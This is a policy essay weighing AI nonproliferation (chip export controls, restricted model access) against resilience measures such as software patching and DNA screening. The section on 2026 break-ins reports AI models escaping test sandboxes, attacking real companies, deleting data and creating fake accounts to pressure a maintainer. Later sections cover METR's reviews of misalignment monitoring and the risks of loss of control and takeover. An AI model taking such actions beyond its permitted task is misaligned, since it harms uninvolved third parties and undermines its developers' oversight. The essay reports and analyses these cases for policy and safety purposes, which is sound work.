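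Triolo thinks hostile language about Chinese AI will "make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier", according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. The article also reports that the journalist Sebastian Mallaby thinks Washington should consider loosening chip export controls in exchange for an AI safety pact. Chan expected Xi to seek some limit on American efforts to hold back Chinese AI, and the Chinese essays are consistent with that. Qi warns that policies focused on containment could widen the technological gap between countries, and Zheng rejects broad denial of technology.

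The events of 2026 give McGuire's view some support. Xi called for cooperation on AI risks on the day the new chip rule took effect, so the controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. The Nunn–Lugar programme also began while the United States and its allies still restricted exports of advanced technology to Russia. But talking is easier than sharing details of attempted attacks or limiting what companies may publish, and China has not publicly committed to either.

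Unequal access to AI models adds to the distrust caused by the controls. Anthropic gave about 150 organisations in 15 countries access to Mythos so that they could repair their systems, but none of them was Chinese, and the company refused a request from a Chinese think tank. American officials have good reason to withhold a powerful hacking tool from a rival, but doing so leaves Chinese banks less able to protect themselves against criminals with similar tools. Each government also wants for itself the hacking abilities it hopes to keep from others, whereas neither would gain from a pandemic. Biology is therefore the more promising subject for a first agreement.

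A bargain like the one Mallaby suggests could help against terrorists if China agreed to withhold the weights of the most dangerous models in return for more chips. A terrorist group doesn't need a large stock of chips, but it benefits directly from published weights. The United States would give up part of its lead over China and would have to trust China to supervise dozens of companies. MacCarthy and Schonander explicitly reject discussing such a trade in the present talks.

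## What can be done with the time that denial buys?

Controls on chips and weights can delay the spread of a dangerous AI ability, often by only a few months. Defenders can use those months to repair software, prepare for epidemics and check who orders risky biological materials. In 2026 Anthropic tried this approach against hacking by giving its Mythos models to selected organisations first. The models found software flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them.

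### Toner's adaptation buffer

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. While only a few companies have a model with that ability, everyone else can learn from its performance what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do.

She gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers and governments can postpone wide availability with limited measures, such as keeping the newest models private for a while. They can also get better at predicting dangerous abilities, so that preparation starts earlier. Suppose tests in January show that AI will be able to attack water companies by June, and an open-weight model gains that ability the following January. Companies that act on the forecast have twelve months to prepare, while those that wait until June have seven. Holding back the open model for another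 three months would give both groups three more months.

For cybersecurity, she suggests training the operators of power grids and similar systems, adding new capabilities to defensive software before attackers have them, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and monitoring disease. She offers these suggestions, many of which require no AI, as a sketch rather than as expert recommendations.

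Toner warns that the buffer may be too short. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, or operators could find their systems too hard to overhaul. Someone might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

### Who had access to Mythos

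Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and says more than 40 other organisations also received Mythos Preview. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations.

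In June, Project Glasswing added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need such tools, but about 200 organisations had them at that point.

Anthropic began a wider release the same month. It launched Claude Fable 5, which has strict safeguards, for general users, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, for work in cybersecurity and biology, according to Neowin's *Anthropic pulls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US export control order*.

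### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic predicted in June that many other AI companies would have models comparable to Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, but OpenAI already had one. AISI published results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 23 days after the Glasswing announcement, and Willison (2026) noted in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities* that the model was generally available. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 per cent of expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Mythos Preview.

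AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed that attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking tests. Anthropic therefore kept some lead, but its restrictions alone gave defenders only about three weeks before the public could use a similar model.

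Attackers who wanted to avoid OpenAI's checks had to wait longer for an open-weight model. In July Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on hacking tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). AISI had warned that the lag it measured for earlier open models did not predict how soon others would match Mythos.

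Developers of open-weight models can lengthen the delay themselves. In October Moonshot said it had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The effect depends on the method, because restoring an ability the model never learned is harder than undoing training that makes it refuse.

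### How repair kept pace

Anthropic reports flaws in open-source software to the maintainers, who are often volunteers, and publishes a running count. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Patched | Not known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|
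| 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 1,499 |
| 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, maintainers received 3,491 more reports and patched 532 more flaws, or one patch for every six or seven reports. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard had shown 421 patches in early September. Maintainers therefore patched about 26 flaws a week that autumn. At that rate, they would need more than three years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

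*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a bleaker count of 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, based on an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains the difference. Garrity counted entries with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas Anthropic's total of 629 covers every reported flaw for which it knows of a released patch. Anthropic's total is the better measure of repair, but even by that count, seven out of eight reported flaws remain unpatched. Neither number includes what Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so both have a commercial interest in how people read the results.

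The backlog overstates the danger, because many reports concern minor flaws or none at all. Of 34 published reports on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the maintainers rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent high or critical, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers. But maintainers have to read mistaken reports before rejecting them, which slows repairs.

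VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding. Attackers may have found the rest useless, or defenders may have fixed them in time; the count is consistent with either explanation.

Paid staff fix flaws faster than volunteers do. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Firefox is open source too, so the main difference from volunteer projects is probably that Mozilla employs security engineers. Companies using another Claude model on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Some volunteer maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

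In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. The company's new service sends unreviewed reports to maintainers who ask for them, which gets reports out sooner but leaves the checking to the maintainers. *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that already keep up with serious reports, which excludes the projects that most need help.

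Doubling the weekly rate of repairs achieves as much as doubling the buffer. At the autumn rate, an extra month of restricted access would have produced about 110 patches, or 2.5 per cent of the backlog. Hiring people to check reports and write patches looks more useful than another month's delay. Hospitals and water companies still have to install the patches, so Anthropic also recommends measures that don't depend on any single patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

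### Defences in biology

When firms that make DNA to order screen a request, their software compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff check that the customer has a legitimate reason for the order. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) calls for AI models inside automated laboratories to make such comparisons and halt production when they find a threat.

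Members of an industry consortium screen orders voluntarily and say they account for about 80 per cent of the world market. That leaves a fifth of the market for an attacker to try, and screening can also fail. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies shipped them. Microsoft researchers found that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. They warned the software's makers privately before publishing in October 2025. This gave the makers a small adaptation buffer, which they used to update their programs to catch about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work.

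At the end of 2025, no American law required companies to screen orders. The Biden administration had made screening a condition of federal research funding, which would not have bound private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new one. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the EU.

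Disease surveillance shortens the time between an outbreak and the response. If infections double every three and a half days, health officials who notice an outbreak two weeks earlier face one-sixteenth as many cases. Laboratories can find viruses in sewage before patients see a doctor. Most of these tests look for particular viruses; broader genetic sequencing costs more but could reveal an unknown one. The International Health Regulations oblige nearly every country to maintain surveillance and report possible international emergencies within 24 hours of assessing them. The United States rejected the latest amendments to these rules in 2025 and left the World Health Organization in January 2026.

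American law also provides for a national stockpile of medical supplies. The stockpile holds enough smallpox vaccine for the whole population, but in early 2020 it had only about 12 million N95 masks, when officials thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year. Masks work against an airborne virus that nobody has seen before. Vaccines have to be designed for a particular virus, so speed matters. mRNA vaccines are fast to design, but in August 2025 the US health department ended 22 projects on them.

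Trials have so far given mixed evidence on how much AI helps novices in a laboratory. Disease surveillance, masks and vaccines would be useful even if AI helps little, because they also protect against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents.

### The cost of nuclear-style intervention

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for this kind of resilience over nonproliferation. They call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on expected rather than proven harm, restricts people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Nuclear nonproliferation required a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments could enforce it, with enormous effort, because bombs need enriched uranium.

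They see no such physical bottleneck in AI. Developers know the main techniques, and rivals match new abilities within months. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous ability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to commercial services, and perhaps the movement of researchers. People could call for the same restrictions on each new technology with dangerous uses. They therefore ask advocates of such measures to say in advance where they would stop.

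Their claim about the bottleneck applies better to running a finished model than to training one, which requires scarce chips. They accept export controls on chips as a modest measure to preserve a national lead.

They also draw on the history of software security. Fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of unusual inputs into software until it crashes, have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could use them, but defenders benefited most. However, a person still had to turn most of those crashes into working attacks, and Mythos Preview can do much of that work. For example, it used a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, to build a method for forging website certificates. The success with fuzzers is therefore encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about models like Mythos.

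Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at resilience, which requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to act together. Nonproliferation is politically easier because a president can impose it on a few companies. But they worry that it is brittle, because one discovery that made training much cheaper could undermine it before anyone had built other defences.

### The case for delay

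The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* predicts that controlling AI will resemble cybersecurity or fraud prevention more than nonproliferation. But banks can tolerate a steady level of fraud and repay customers, whereas a single release of a pathogen could start a pandemic, and its victims could not be repaid. Defenders also have to protect whole populations, and many defences take years to put in place. Power companies, for example, often keep control equipment for decades.

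Delay has some value even if nobody uses the time. Suppose once an ability is widely available, it has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophic attack. Postponing availability by six months avoids about half a percentage point of risk. If the attack would cost $10 trillion, that is worth $50 billion, probably far more than a developer would lose by withholding help with virology from unverified users for six months. A defence that halves the yearly probability is better, because it avoids half a point of risk every year, but it may not be ready in time.

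The inputs are invented, and the conclusion depends on how governments and developers obtain the delay. A company can hold back one skill cheaply, but supervising every open model and server would cost much more, and that cost would continue for as long as the policy lasted.

Toner and many nonproliferation advocates disagree less than their public arguments suggest. She finds that some of them, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time to adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that restricting access might help in the short run. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang disagree with her more, because they want to deny terrorists the most dangerous abilities indefinitely.

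### Where denial and resilience meet

Limited denial supports resilience when it gives defenders something that attackers lack. Software companies normally keep a new flaw secret for up to 90 days while the maintainer writes a fix. Glasswing extended this practice to the tool that finds the flaws. DNA screening, which is both a defence and a form of denial, restricts a physical product that an attacker needs. It therefore also answers much of the objection that AI has no such bottleneck.

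Denial can hinder defence when a restriction also keeps defenders out. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The government's letter gave no details of the danger, though the company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Commerce Department revoked the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. For 18 days, security teams could not use either model to look for flaws, while attackers could still use other companies' models.

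Narrower access rules cause less of this damage. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing and its programme for verified security professionals into three levels of access, as Todd describes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. But large companies can prove their identity and meet security requirements more easily than a volunteer maintainer or a small water company. If those defenders have to wait until the ability is public, they get it at the same time as attackers.

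## Does the focus on rogue states and terrorists miss the main sources of AI risk?

Many critics of AI nonproliferation think the greatest dangers come from the companies and governments that would carry it out. In 2026, models at leading developers broke into other organisations' computers although nobody had meant to harm those organisations, which supports the critics on one point. But the damage was limited, and experts in a large survey thought attacks using AI were about as likely to cause a catastrophe as the risks the critics emphasise.

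### The objections

One objection is that keeping chips from countries such as Russia does not prevent a leading AI company from losing control of its own system. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it. MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty against building superintelligence, sees this as the main danger. A system too capable to control would probably appear first at a company with excellent engineers and a huge number of chips. The largest known AI data centre has nearly 190 times the computing power of the 8,000 H100 chips that reached Russia through India in 2024.

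Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They describe a developer that automates AI research completely, running 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress became only ten times as fast, a decade of development would take a year, and people might no longer understand what the copies were doing. No terrorist group could attempt this, but Hendrycks and colleagues think a developer that tried it at full speed with today's safeguards would probably lose control.

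Other critics see the race between the United States and China as the main source of risk. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about the race, and warn that officials who fear falling behind might accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control of AI. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept only a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere, a limit more than 30,000 times as strict.

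Some critics think neither the United States nor China gains much by being careful alone, so they would rather have an agreement between the two than tighter controls on smaller countries. Suppose, for illustration, that rushing to build superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and that an extra year of safety work would cut this to 2 per cent. If the United States takes the year and China does not, the world still faces a 10 per cent risk from China's project, and the United States has given up its lead. If both take the year, the danger falls by about four-fifths.

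Distrust could also make an accident worse. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes how a government might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack and retaliate before anyone knew what had happened.

Other critics fear what powerful governments and companies might do with AI that works as intended. Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought argued in 2025 that a few people at the top of a government or an AI company could use AI to seize power. A coup normally needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to take part, but AI systems might replace them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar argument about whole societies, that ordinary people can restrain the powerful partly because economies and states need their work and consent. Strict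 nonproliferation could increase this danger by leaving the strongest AI with a few companies and governments.

The word "rogue" also lets established powers present themselves as responsible guardians. Hendrycks and colleagues want controls on chip smuggling to keep decisions with "more responsible states". They describe the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an agreement to keep fissile material from terrorists, although the treaty mainly restrains governments. In 1998, after India tested nuclear weapons, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, called the existing order "nuclear apartheid". In 2026, according to Xiao, China's commerce ministry similarly accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism" when Treasury Secretary Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies.

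This complaint matters because the nonproliferation plan depends on other governments to inspect data centres and pursue smugglers, and they will be reluctant to enforce rules they think mainly protect American power. It does not, however, justify letting more states have dangerous AI.

### Misuse as a respectable stand-in

Toner suspects that some advocates talk about terrorists because their real fear, that AI systems will take over, sounds stranger. When she presses them, she often finds that they worry about takeover at least as much as misuse. She thinks they cite misuse as a "fig leaf" and lose credibility by doing so, because listeners hear a demand for permanent and intrusive control over computers.

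Her evidence comes from her own conversations, so it is hard to know how common this is. She does not accuse Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang of it, and they write openly and at length about loss of control. But advocates who give the wrong reason for a policy may end up with the wrong policy. Preventing a takeover requires a policy that targets the frontier, while stopping terrorists requires one that targets a fixed level of capability. Toner doubts that security features built into chips would stop terrorists, but thinks they might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an agreement. A law written to stop terrorists could leave frontier projects unrestricted, much as American export rules don't limit how many chips a company can install in Virginia.

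### Break-ins by AI models in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts. The models reached systems at Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records. By September, Anthropic had found four incidents in which Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during hacking exercises:

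- Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into accounts belonging to third parties, but stopped once it recognised that they were real.
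- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

In each of Anthropic's cases, the model had instructions to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. According to the instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The models also ran without the hacking safeguards used in Anthropic's public products. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that the systems they attacked were simulated.

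Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the target was real, and the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models were reckless and tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified finishing the task. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, where a model's behaviour departs so far from what its developer intended.

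The British institute AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its own test of Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

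These incidents show that a leading developer's model can attack people whom nobody intended to harm. They also show that a developer can take months to notice, since Anthropic did not find the January Opus 4.6 incident until August. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on rival states to deter projects that might lose control of their AI. Such delays are a problem for that approach because a rival can hardly threaten a developer over a danger the developer has not noticed.

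The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI systems will try to take over. All four of Anthropic's cases began with an instruction to hack something. Each model worked alone on its assigned task, and the company found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. It judged the British test more harshly, calling the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious as the four, although it relied partly on Claude to review the transcripts.

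Criminals who deliberately misused AI reached more victims in the same period. The ShinyHunters affiliate in Anthropic's report on misuse took data from about 200 victims. People who worry about misuse have the stronger case on the number of organisations harmed so far, while their critics have the stronger case on how well developers understand the models they are building.

American politicians have begun to use the word "rogue" for AI models as well as for states. On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI", and the title referred to the models rather than to foreign governments. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) discussed the OpenAI incident and similar patterns across the industry. Painter is president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has reviewed developers' own risk estimates.

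### METR's reviews

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Internal use matters because developers often run a model for their own research before they sell it, and give it access to valuable code and computers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judges that misalignment the company knows about, or that appears only in certain situations, is less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through the company's own use. This supports the critics who place the danger inside the leading developers.

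Anthropic nevertheless considered the overall risk low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that claim for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but more because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe than because of its safeguards and training. They called the company's analysis "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

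Their conclusion is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but less so about later ones, because developers are working hard to remove the limits on capability that kept the risk low. The review was also light, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

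METR had much better access for its November work on AI that speeds up AI research, the process that Hendrycks and colleagues fear could run out of control. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but they thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

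METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is missing most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic removed it because it could help other developers move faster, so readers cannot check most of the reasoning. This is a kind of nonproliferation, applied to research methods instead of chips. It may slow the race a little, but it also makes it harder for the public to judge how close a leading developer is to automating its own research.

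### How experts rank the risks

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to compare 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, with three rounds in which experts gave ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's answers and could then revise their own. For each risk within their expertise, participants spread their probabilities over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide. The estimates covered the five years to late 2030, first assuming that nobody added new safeguards and then assuming that governments and companies adopted cost-effective ones.

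| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | 95 per cent interval | With cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | Not given here | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The "Weapons and cyberattacks" category comes closest to what nonproliferation is meant to prevent, but it also covers great powers that build autonomous weapons. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, so it fits neither the case for nonproliferation nor the critics' case. The last three rows match the critics' concerns about abuse of power, loss of control and racing. The published intervals overlap so much that the order of the rows means little. Adding the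 probabilities of the critics' three risks, which come to more than 50 per cent, would be a mistake because the risks overlap and nobody asked the experts for a combined probability.

Saeri and colleagues also asked all participants, whatever their speciality, to name the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, named by 26.8 per cent of participants, and concentration of power ranked second, named by 23.5 per cent. This suggests that participants saw misuse as a major concern, but not the only one.

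The absolute numbers are less reliable than the comparison. The financial threshold is fairly low, since the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack alone caused about $10 billion in damage. Forecasting tournaments that defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths, have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. Participants also had to imagine the cost-effective safeguards for themselves, which makes it hard to interpret one of the more hopeful results, that safeguards would cut the risk from competition by more than half.

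The experts held general-purpose AI developers and governments most responsible for nearly all of the risks. They assigned comparatively little responsibility to the companies that supply computing power, on which chip controls depend. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility to include both contributing to a risk and being able to reduce it, so the answers suggest that rules for developers deserve at least as much attention as rules for chip buyers. The answers do not show who the experts thought would carry out an attack.

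### The case for worrying about rogue actors

Advocates of nonproliferation can reply that the same model could be far more dangerous in a terrorist's hands than in its developer's, because their intentions differ. A developer whose model attacks outsiders wants the attacks to stop. Anthropic, for example, notified the affected organisations, improved its monitoring and measured lower rates of harmful behaviour in newer models. A terrorist who wanted mass death would look for the model's most harmful use, keep trying after failures and hide any progress. Such an attacker would also work to cause the failures that have to happen by chance in an accident.

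An organisation that means no harm can do more damage than a determined attacker if its capabilities are much greater. The influenza pandemic of 1977, which killed about 700,000 people, most likely began with a vaccine trial or a laboratory accident, while the anthrax letters of 2001, a deliberate attack, killed five.

Advocates also point out that very few people could be enough to cause a disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues apply this argument to loss of control as well as to bioweapons, since one person could deliberately release a capable AI agent with instructions to survive and spread. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many people hold a model. Suppose five developers each have a 1 per cent chance per year of losing control of a dangerous model. The chance that at least one does is 4.9 per cent. If 10,000 people have downloaded an equally capable model, and each has a one in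 100,000 chance per year of releasing it disastrously, the combined chance is 9.5 per cent. The second group is more dangerous overall, even though each member is a thousand times less likely to cause a disaster.

This calculation assumes that the two groups' models are equally dangerous at any given time. But the developers reach each new level of ability months earlier, when nobody has experience with it. If the first system to reach a certain level is uncontrollable, the disaster will happen before anyone can download a copy.

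Theft and publication also connect the two kinds of risk. Anthropic found that its newest live monitors reliably block the behaviour seen in its 2026 incidents. But those monitors are separate from the model's weights, and a thief would have no reason to install them. If a developer has poor security, a thief could therefore obtain a reckless model that the developer had contained on its own servers. Open models can also help with containment, as one did for Hugging Face, so a broad ban on them could remove a useful defence against accidents at leading developers.

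The best defence of "Superintelligence Strategy" is that nonproliferation is only one part of its plan. Hendrycks and colleagues treat rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI as three separate threats. They rely on deterrence to restrain great powers and discourage reckless attempts at superintelligence, and they call for extensive monitoring wherever AI automates AI research. It is therefore unfair to criticise their smuggling controls for failing to end the AI race, which they address through deterrence.

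But governments can adopt one part without the others. The United States has detailed rules on where AI chips may go, while METR could examine Anthropic's research only because the company agreed. The objection is therefore stronger against the policies governments have adopted than against the plan as written.

### Which policies reduce which risks?

| Policy | Terrorists and embargoed states | Loss of control at developers | Racing and abuse of power |
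|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licences based on country | Hinder states, but hardly affect terrorists | Little effect | May increase distrust |
| Customer checks and refusals | Hinder terrorists and criminals | Little effect | Little effect |
| Ban on publishing the most dangerous models | Delays terrorists' access | Little effect on developers' own use | May concentrate power |
| Screening of DNA orders | Hinders attackers | Could also hinder an uncontrolled AI system | Little effect |
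| Protection of weights | Prevents theft | Makes it harder for a model to escape | Makes it harder for rivals to steal a lead |
| Independent testing and incident reports | Reveal dangerous skills | Reveal dangerous behaviour | Could build trust if both countries take part |
| Monitoring of AI agents inside companies | May catch insiders | Catches some harmful actions | Little effect |
| Inventory of all large data centres | Reveals large diversions | Could support limits on training | Could help verify an agreement |
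| Agreed limits on frontier development | Delay later copies | Allow more time for safety work | Ease the race if both sides comply |
| Legal limits on official and corporate use of AI | Little effect | Little effect | Restrain abuse of power |

Protecting weights is particularly useful for addressing both concerns, because it can help prevent terrorists from stealing a model and the model from copying itself out of its developer's control. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists the security of weights among the company's defences against its own models. Independent tests also address both concerns. A test of hacking skill, for example, measures what a criminal could do with the model and what the model could do if it acted against instructions.

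An inventory of chips is useful to both sides only if it covers American data centres as well as foreign ones. Inspectors who look for chips missing from Malaysia are enforcing nonproliferation. If they also knew how many chips each leading American and Chinese developer was using, they could help enforce a limit on training runs.

Slowing frontier AI development would also delay terrorists' access, at least for a while. For example, if a leading developer's model were due to reach a dangerous level of hacking skill in January and open models were due to match it in May, an agreement that postponed the first date to July would postpone the second to November, provided the four-month lag stayed the same. Defenders could use the extra months to repair software. Anthropic supports a coordinated slowdown that outsiders can verify, mainly to give safety research time to catch up. A slowdown by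 one company would achieve less, because a competitor's model could reach the same skill level on the original date.

Some measures against proliferation clearly make other AI risks harder to reduce. Country-based licences can keep a North Korean data centre small, but if they convince China that the United States wants to hold back the whole Chinese economy, they make an agreement on frontier development harder to reach. A ban on publishing virologist-level models could delay a bioterrorist, but it would leave those models with the companies whose power some critics want to limit. A government could reduce this problem by giving vetted universities and independent safety researchers access to them.
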